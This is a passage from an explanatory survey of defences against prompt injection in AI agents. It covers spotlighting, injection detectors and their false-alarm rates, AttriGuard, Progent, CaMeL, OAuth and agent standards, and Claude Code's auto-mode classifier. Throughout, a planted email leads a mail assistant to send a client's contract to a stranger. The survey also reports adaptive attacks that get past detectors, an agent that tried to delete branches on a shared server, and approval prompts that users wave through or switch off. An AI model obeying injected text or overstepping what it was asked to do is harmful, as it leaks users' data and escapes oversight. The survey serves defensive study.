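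The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents containing an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt hardly helped, and delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. In summarisation tasks, datamarking reduced the rate from roughly 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, and only GPT-4 could work with it reliably. The tests covered only models from 2023 and one very simple kind of attack.

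Hines and colleagues admit they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They compare it to early telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices down the same line at different frequencies. This kept the network from accidentally confusing the two, but people could imitate the tones to make free calls, and the networks eventually moved control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting likewise separates two kinds of text within one channel.

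According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of emails. This worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of injected phrases, so the model was less likely to act on them but could still summarise the email. Marking may therefore help more by making text read less like an instruction than by showing the model where it came from. That would fit the experiments with role probes, in which style had more influence than the label.

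Results with newer models are mixed. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that spotlighting raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-14B from 81.9% to 88.7% in AgentDojo's simulated bank. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect on two other models. In the INFUSE tests, delimiters cut successful attacks by more than half, and explicit instructions worked even better.

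Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as spotlighting. *RAISED* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's version puts delimiters around each tool result, the method Hines and colleagues advised against. Poor results with that version don't show how well datamarking or encoding would work on current models.

### Detectors that read incoming text

Most injection detectors, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, are small classifiers that scan each email, web page or tool result before it enters the context. They return a score, like moderation classifiers, but their developers train them on injections instead of insults, so they may flag an injected request for a contract even if it is polite.

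In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without any attack and recorded the results. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a result containing only a notice that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless results and, because most tasks involve several results, would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

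Liu then added injections and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each test. The table shows four of the detectors. The second test, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the third, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming questions.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks interrupted at the default threshold | Injections caught in AgentDojo | In τ-bench | In BIPIA |
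| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard performs best on BIPIA but is nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those attacks no more often than ones absent from its training data. Detectors apparently recognise injections best in the kind of document they were trained on. A firm should therefore test a detector on its own agent's tool results.

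Liu used only fixed attacks and tested no closed commercial services, which leaves out Prompt Shields.

Harmless text about security is especially hard to classify. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and measured their F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. One detector scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related texts from public sources. No threshold gave any of the three an F1 of at least 0.95 while keeping false alarms on those texts to 10%. The texts were chosen as a stress test, but an IT department's inbox may contain many similar ones.

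Some detectors raise far more false alarms than others. *WARD* (2026) reports that its detector for agents that browse the web flagged about 0.2% of steps in 802 harmless tasks and barely reduced the agent's performance. Another detector in the same test flagged 11.6% of steps and reduced performance by 9.8%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's systems read one million documents, 100 of which contain injections. The detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

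| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains an injection | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of documents with injections, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

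On a test set of 100 injections and 100 harmless documents, the same detector would raise 95 real alarms and one false one, so it would look excellent. For half of the alarms to be real in the firm's case, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless documents.

If someone spends a minute on each alarm, the firm needs 168 hours to find 95 injections. If the harness blocks whatever the detector flags, the firm loses 9,999 harmless documents, and five injections still get through. False alarms are more likely in long tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless tool results has about a 40% chance of at least one.

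### Detectors that read the model's activity

A detector can also examine the model's internal vectors while it reads a text. Zhu and colleagues recorded these vectors in nine open models, both when an injection had redirected the agent and when the agent kept to its task. They trained probes to tell the two apart. At a 5% false alarm rate, the probes caught between 86% and 100% of the redirected cases, depending on the model.

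For Qwen3-14B, a probe caught 97% when it ran as the model read the tool result, but only 53% when it ran as the model made its next tool call. Detecting the injection early also lets the harness stop the agent before it has done anything.

These detection rates are better than most of Liu's, but the two tests aren't comparable. Liu allowed only 1% false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested each probe on cases from the same simulated bank with the same four kinds of attack, so the probes may have learned to recognize those attacks rather than redirection in general. A firm that uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't read the model's internal vectors, so only the provider could run such a detector.

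### Testing what caused an action

The tool call itself is the remaining place to check. AttriGuard, a system from He and colleagues, tests whether the model would still propose a call if it could use outside text as information but could no longer follow instructions in it.

1. After reading the stranger's email, the model proposes a call to send the contract. The harness holds the call back.
2. The harness makes a copy of the context with the same request from the employee and the same earlier actions. A second model has rewritten all outside text in the copy. It turns command-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct requests into reports, so the copy says that the sender would like the contract.
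3. The agent's model runs on this copy and proposes its next calls, which the harness does not carry out.
4. The harness compares the two runs. It blocks the original call if the second run has no call to the same tool, and executes it if the second run has an identical one. If the tool matches but the details differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the employee's request.
5. In place of a blocked call's result, the agent gets an empty result and a warning to keep to the employee's task. It can then finish the summary.

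If the employee had asked for the contract to go to a client whose address was in an email, the rewritten email would still contain the address. The second run would probably produce the same call, and the harness would execute it.

He and colleagues define the quantity they want to estimate as the control effect of outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model proposes the call in the original context, and p₀(c) is the probability when outside text supplies only information. If p(c) is 90% and p₀(c) is 1%, the effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If p₀(c) is 85% instead, the effect is 0.06, and the employee's request is more likely to be the cause. Commercial interfaces don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model once more and checks whether it still proposes the call.

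The copy keeps the agent's earlier actions because two separate runs would soon diverge for harmless reasons. Letting the agent work only from the rewritten text loses details, which lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.6% to 61.8% in a test with GPT-4.1-mini.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed kinds of attack to zero. Without it, the average rates were 16.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% for Llama 3.3. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for Llama. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there were only 92 tasks. The average time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini and from 14 to 41 for Llama.

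Against adaptive attacks with up to 200 attempts per case, AttriGuard failed in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The other defences compared failed in 24.6% to 82.0% of cases. All of AttriGuard's failures involved an action that could look like a sensible step in the user's task. Information alone is enough to prompt such an action, as with the travel refund.

He and colleagues also left out attacks that need no tool call, such as one that makes a summary omit an urgent complaint. These results don't cover tasks in which the user lets outside text decide what to do, either.

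*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar replays but combines evidence from several steps, because an email the agent reads early may affect a much later action. When outside text seems to have caused an action, the system removes the instruction-like parts and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the paper's main AgentDojo tests, and the false-alarm rate on harmless tasks was 2.1% to 5.2%.

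### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Detectors that read incoming text do worse when attacks adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark, compared ten defences under a fixed attack and under adaptive ones. The table gives attack success rates for three filters that protected the older GPT-4o-mini.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
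| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard did better with the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the adaptive attack succeeded 4.6% of the time. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so a detector tested on that model alone would seem to work even if it detected nothing.

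Detection also depends on how users phrase their requests. Adaptive attacks got past the detector PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 54.2% when the request left the choice of action to outside text. If an employee asks an agent to do everything on a shared to-do list, an item added by an attacker looks like the others, so a detector has little to distinguish it by.

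In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that the attack success rate with PIGuard rose from 14.6% to 33.3% when the same injections were less explicit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, defeated 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

### What a leaky filter is good for

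Supporters of detectors can reply that an imperfect filter is still useful. If it stops 19 out of 20 attempts that would otherwise succeed, an attacker needs about 20 times as many attempts to succeed, assuming the attempts are independent. Liu recommends detectors as filters to combine with other protection.

Failed attempts can also help the firm identify an attacker. In the illustrative example, a single alarm is almost certainly false, but three in a row from one sender are much stronger evidence of an attack. If errors were independent, three injections would all trigger alarms 86% of the time, and three harmless emails only once in a million. In practice errors are not independent, since a newsletter with an unusual layout might trigger an alarm every week. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also test injections privately, so the firm may receive only the one that works.

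Anthropic has described using two detectors in Claude Code, its programming agent. The first scans files, web pages and other tool results before they enter the context. If something looks like an injection, the detector leaves it in place and adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked. A mistaken warning does much less harm than mistakenly blocking a document the agent needs. The second detector is a classifier that judges each action before the agent carries it out, so that a person doesn't have to approve it.

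The security blog mbgsec (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for the second detector, which works in two stages. A fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and adding a slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the share of bad actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% for 52 real actions where the agent overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for 1,000 artificial data leaks. The detector doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, because a misled agent could produce a persuasive excuse. mbgsec agrees with Anthropic's decision to prioritize reducing false alarms, but comments that "Security gets no new guarantees."

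Despite these error rates, the classifier appears to catch more dangerous commands than the people it replaces. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, in which people caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and the commands were dangerous in themselves. The classifier might more often miss an injected instruction to send a contract, because sending a contract is an ordinary action for a mail assistant.

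## Deciding which actions are authorised

A call to send a contract doesn't look dangerous in itself, so the harness has to check whether this contract may go to this address at this person's request. This check is called action authorisation. Programmers faced the problem long before language models, and the best-known account of it is about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

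### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write there. That folder also held the company's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it using its own permission to write to the folder.

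According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Banning certain file names would not have helped for long, because the list of sensitive files changes and some people have good reason to write to them. Tymshare first let programs switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody could give it a capability they didn't have.

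The mail assistant is the same kind of deputy, because it has the employee's rights and also reads requests from strangers. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but language models are "inherently confusable", as David C puts it. Capabilities still help if the harness controls them. If the harness gives the assistant a capability to write to only one client, no email can make the assistant write to anyone else. But an assistant with capabilities for ten clients can still choose the wrong one.

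David C therefore advises developers to ask what would happen if an attacker could use the model's tools directly, and to limit the damage with ordinary code. The same post repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant could not search the shared files or send anything while working on the stranger's message. That would stop the leak, but the assistant would also be unable to answer a client's question with a price list from the shared files.

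### One tool call, from login to log

When the model proposes a call to send the contract, the mail server first needs proof that the caller may use the employee's mailbox. The usual proof is an access token, a string that a separate authorisation server issues after the employee logs in and agrees. If the employee gave the assistant a password instead, the mail server couldn't tell the assistant from the employee, and the assistant could do everything the employee can. Under OAuth, the common standard for access tokens, a token can carry limits. The token's scopes list the permitted kinds of access, such as reading mail, its audience is the service that may accept it, and it expires after a set time.

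Many organisations don't use these limits well. A NIST post from August 2026 describes many of the identity problems with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". These include shared credentials, tokens that never change, overly broad roles and too many approval requests, according to *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance.

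Even a well-designed token would not stop the stranger. A scope for sending mail usually covers every recipient and every attachment. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but a misled agent may use its own token seconds after reading the email. The token would pass the server's checks because it is genuine, has not expired and permits sending mail. Those checks prove that the employee allowed the assistant to send mail, but not that the employee wants this message sent.

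The harness can check more than the mail server can because it can compare the tool and its arguments with a policy. This check fails if the rules are too broad or if it relies on facts that an attacker can supply. For example, if the harness looked up a client's address in the latest email sent under the client's name, it would accept an address supplied by an attacker impersonating the client.

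The harness then asks the employee to approve some calls. The employee may misunderstand the request or approve it without reading it. The harness must also execute exactly the call that the employee approved. If the model changes the address or someone replaces the attached file after approval, the approval no longer covers what the harness sends.

Finally, the harness records the call. If the assistant uses the employee's login and the log contains only the account name, the employee will appear to have sent the contract. A useful entry also identifies the agent, the request it was working on and the rule that allowed the call. David C suggests also logging the model's full input and output, and investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early attempts may leave traces.

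### A policy for the mail assistant

The firm could give the harness a policy like this one.

```
read_mail(mailbox):
    allow if the mailbox belongs to the employee

search_files(folder):
    allow if the employee may open the folder

send_message(to, text, files):
    deny if "to" is not in the client list
    deny if any file belongs to a different client
    ask the employee if there are any files
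    allow otherwise

anything else:
    deny
```

The harness reads the lines for the proposed tool in order and applies the first one that matches. The client list and the ownership of each file come from the firm's own records, which an incoming email can't change.

First, the employee asks the assistant to send Meyer the contract. The model proposes a message to Meyer's address with Meyer's contract attached. The address is in the client list and the file belongs to that client, so neither of the first two lines applies. The third applies because the message has a file attached. The harness shows the employee the address and the file name, the employee approves, and the message goes out.

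Next, the employee asks for a summary of today's mail, and the stranger's email leads the model to propose sending the contract to an outside address. The address is not in the client list, so the harness denies the call at the first line. The harness does not use the email's wording to decide, so the wording cannot change the result. The model receives a refusal and can still write the summary.

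This policy would also catch some mistakes that no attacker caused. If the model addressed a message to one Meyer and attached the other's contract, the policy's second line would block it. But if the model chose the wrong Meyer for both the recipient and the contract, only the employee could notice the error.

The policy also has gaps. Messages without attachments go out unchecked, so the model could paste the contract into the body of a message to another client. New clients can't receive anything until someone adds them to the list. The rules are also the same for every request, even though an assistant asked only to summarise mail doesn't need to send any.

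### Policies that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last problem with a system that produces a separate policy for each task and enforces it outside the model. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, when a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and continues with the rest of the task.

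A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. But an agent often learns only later what a task requires. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to complete the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the tasks include summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it needs more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

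The policy model proposes changes as new information arrives, and this time it does read outside text, so an attacker may mislead it. Progent therefore checks each proposal. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. A solver, a program that determines whether a logical statement holds in all cases, tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If this is true, the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. In the example, the changes go as follows.

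1. Adding the tools to read recent mail and post to Slack expands the policy, so it needs approval.
2. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name only narrows the policy, so it needs none.
3. If the injected instruction leads the policy model to propose a tool for sending email, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The set of permitted calls can therefore never grow without approval. The proof doesn't guarantee that the remaining permissions are the right ones. If the approved policy allowed Slack messages to anyone, a misled policy model could restrict them to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it narrows the policy.

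With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The first policy without later changes reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

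These results partly reflect the benchmark. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper mainly from NVIDIA, that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require a new plan or policy partway through. A fixed policy will do well on the other 91, but an agent that has to discover its next steps as it works would probably request approval more often.

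Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs, which may be why a control adapted from it did not help in the INFUSE tests. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded involved an attacker's tool whose name and description resembled those of a tool the task needed. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

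### Who writes the rules

A firm could write all the rules itself, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people easily make mistakes when writing policies, and that Progent's guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete. For some tasks, nobody can write a complete policy in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of debugging, where a programmer doesn't know at the start which files and logs they will need.

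Letting a model write the rules saves this work but gives an attacker another model to mislead. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent because its policy model reads unrestricted outside text when it proposes changes. The solver will flag any change that expands the policy, but somebody still has to refuse it. Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge policy changes only if it received a short, structured description of the change instead of the text that prompted it. The model would then answer one narrow question, such as whether the change is malicious.

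Progent lets the firm, the developer and the user, in descending order of rank, each add permanent rules. A lower-ranked rule can restrict the agent further but can't lift a prohibition set by a higher-ranked one. This suits the mail assistant, because the firm could forbid sending personnel files to anyone outside the firm, while a model works out which of the remaining tools the employee's request needs.

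Some decisions need a person even if every model works perfectly. When a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user knows which ones count. If a web page recommends a software package that seems to fit the task, the agent can't always tell whether installing it is acceptable. Xiang and colleagues want the system to ask the user in such cases, which assumes that the user will think about the question.

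### What an approval is worth

Claude Code was the coding agent whose users approved 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August 2026. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people check, because each tester received one clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These rates may be lower than in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline still suggests that each further prompt makes people less attentive.

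Many users also switch the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. A firm that relies on staff to approve actions should therefore check whether they are still being asked.

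What people are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users may reject many plans because they want the work done differently rather than because they have noticed a danger, but they evidently read the plans. A plan describes what will happen to the project, whereas even a programmer may find a shell command hard to interpret.

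For the mail assistant, the approval prompt should show the recipient's address, the client's name and the attached file, taken from the call that the harness will execute. A summary written by the model would be less reliable, because a misled model might describe the message as routine. Captain Compliance recommends reserving prompts for rare steps with serious consequences. Under the example policy, the assistant could send price lists without a prompt if the firm listed them as public, so the employee would have fewer requests to read.

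### Sandboxes and automated approval

One way to avoid permission prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only certain files and network addresses. The agent can work there without asking because its mistakes can't spread. However, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, developers must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox therefore suits an agent that edits a copy of some code better than it suits a mail assistant, which has to exchange messages with outsiders.

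Another option is to let software approve actions. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can review and undo. The remaining actions, such as running shell commands, generally go to the classifier described in the previous section. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

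The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so an injected instruction in a file can't reach it directly. But without those results, the classifier also can't check some of the agent's actions. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

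Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, since the user may have meant only the local copies. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

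Consent is even harder to judge when one agent delegates a task to another, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and everything the second agent does then seems authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the user's words are still available, and again when the second agent returns its results.

Anthropic has published several comparisons of varying strength that favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, tried artificial attacks against the classifier. The classifier missed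 12% of attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

Anthropic commissioned a third company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios with injected instructions, ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three new Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about automated approval, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review.

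Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result, with auto mode missing 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because some of those actions never reached the classifier. The scenarios were chosen for their ambiguity, so this figure is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary work, but they do cover the cases where authorisation is hardest to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

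### Standards for agents in 2026

Several organisations worked on common rules for these decisions in 2026. No law requires private firms to follow any of them, though a customer could require it in a contract.

The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, revised on 28 July 2026, apply OAuth to connections between agents and tool servers. A server must check that each token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. A token issued for the file store therefore can't be used at the mail server. If a token lacks a necessary scope, the server should refuse the call and list the required scopes. The client can then request a new token. The request should also include the scopes the client requested before, so an agent's rights can accumulate over a long task.

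Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that this revision of the protocol contains no fundamentally new ideas. It mostly clarifies established OAuth practice for agents that work with many servers. For example, a client must use its credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them. The revision also explains how a client can request refresh tokens, which let it obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire, so an agent can keep working long after the employee using it has gone home.

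Authorisation is optional in the protocol, but developers who implement it for web connections are expected to follow these rules. Tool servers that run on the user's own computer get their credentials another way. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that many implementations still omit the check on a token's audience. The rules cover access to a server but not whether a particular message should go to a particular person.

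OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* deals with that later decision. It defines hooks, fixed points in an agent's operation where outside software can apply a policy, so that a firm can use the same policy with agents from different makers. The standard appeared in May 2026 under a free licence, and its founders said in a statement carried by Business Wire that no single company controls it. In September OWASP announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

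The Agent Control Standard is still at an early stage. According to its conformance rules, version 0.1.0 has a mandatory core and several optional profiles, one of which records the provenance of individual fields. The mail assistant's harness would need that record to distinguish an address supplied by the employee from one in a stranger's email, but a product could conform to the core without it. A copy of the project's roadmap leaves support for denying or changing calls within the Model Context Protocol to a third version.

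Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose. One possible verdict sends an action to an approver, and the harness must block the action if no approver is available. Adopting either specification is voluntary.

NIST is working on how an organisation should identify its agents and grant them rights. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The standards under consideration include OAuth and the Model Context Protocol (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). Chains in which one agent calls another, which calls a third, remain an open question. The project's scope is still undecided,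 and its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still invites comments.

In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidance on a related subject, the security of access tokens in general. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes it as recommendations to US federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidance is meant to keep tokens away from attackers, but the stranger who wants the contract doesn't need to steal a token because the assistant already has one.

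## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A check on tool calls runs only after a model has read the stranger's email and proposed a call. Other designs set up the system beforehand so that the email cannot affect which tools the assistant calls, even if it completely misleads the model that reads it.

### Three rules of thumb

The simplest guidance, from Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is to avoid giving an agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Anyone who can get text into such an agent's context may be able to steal the data. The mail assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as it can read the inbox, which holds private mail and accepts messages from anybody. A tool for sending mail adds the third. Removing that tool may not be enough, because Willison also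 counts loading an image or showing a link as a way to send information out, as in the EchoLeak case.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar warning into a limit. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input (A), it can reach private data or sensitive systems (B), and it can change something or communicate externally (C). An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule also covers an email that makes an assistant delete other mail. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and the table adds what a firm would lose in each case.

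| Properties kept | What the assistant may do | What the firm loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Read all mail, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Unsupervised replies to new contacts |
| A and C | Read and send freely, but without access to real mail or files | Almost everything the assistant is for |
| B and C | Use private data and send freely, but read only mail from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |

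The first row is probably the only practical one for an office. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a user may approve a message without reading it. The rule applies to one session at a time, but a session that loads a saved note based on the stranger's email should still count as having property A.

David C repeats a stricter rule than Meta's, that a model has only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. If the context contains text from a colleague and a stranger, the model should presumably have only the rights that both of them have, which may be none. Taken literally, the rule stops any single model from both reading strangers' mail and acting for the employee. A developer who wants both abilities can split them between two models.

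### A planner that never reads the mail

Willison proposed such a division in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the employee's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$summary1`, and the privileged model can refer to the output by that name without receiving the text. When the employee asks for a summary of today's mail, the privileged model has the harness display `$summary1`. The stranger's email may corrupt the summary, but the model that reads the email can't search for the contract or send it.

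The pattern has a weakness when outside text has to supply a detail of the action. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send Meyer the contract, using the address in Meyer's latest email. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a manipulated email could make it return a different one. The assistant would then send the contract to the wrong person, even though the email had not changed its plan.

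Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this weakness in 2025 and built CaMeL to address it. CaMeL records where every value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the mechanism, which would handle the request about Meyer as follows.

1. The privileged model receives only the employee's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python:

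```
email = get_last_email(sender="Meyer")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
contract = get_file("Meyer contract")
send_email(to=address, files=[contract])
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program can require the answer to have the form of an email address, which rules out free text.
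4. The interpreter gives `address` the same tag as `email`, because it derived one from the other.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy that requires a trusted recipient. If the firm's own records list the address, the message goes out. If they don't, the interpreter can ask the employee to approve it.

The email can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing before the interpreter fetched any mail. This resembles a parameterised database query. The division also helps protect privacy. Reading an email is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the employee's own computer, and the company that provides the privileged model would never receive the mail.

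*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't stop a misled agent from mailing out sensitive data, whereas CaMeL checks the origin of the data in each call. The paper also recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language that has bounded loops and simple conditions, because Python features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

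*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo as showing almost no successful attacks while utility stayed high. Three other 2026 papers, *AgentSys*, *SecureClaw* and *Kairos*, re-ran CaMeL on the same benchmark and confirmed the security but not the high utility.

| Re-run | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AgentSys*, February | 0% | 30.0% |
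| *SecureClaw*, June | 0% (0 of 629) | 29.9% (29 of 97) |
| *Kairos*, October | 0.4% | 40.4% |

In the October test, the same model without protection completed 87.0% of harmless tasks, and 28.3% of attacks on it succeeded. All three papers present a competing system, so none of the researchers had much reason to get the best out of CaMeL, and the SecureClaw researchers also had to adapt its released code. Even so, the three results are close enough to suggest that a firm using CaMeL as released would lose a lot of functionality. The firm would also pay more, since CaMeL used more tokens than any other method in the February comparison.

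### Labels for trust and for readers

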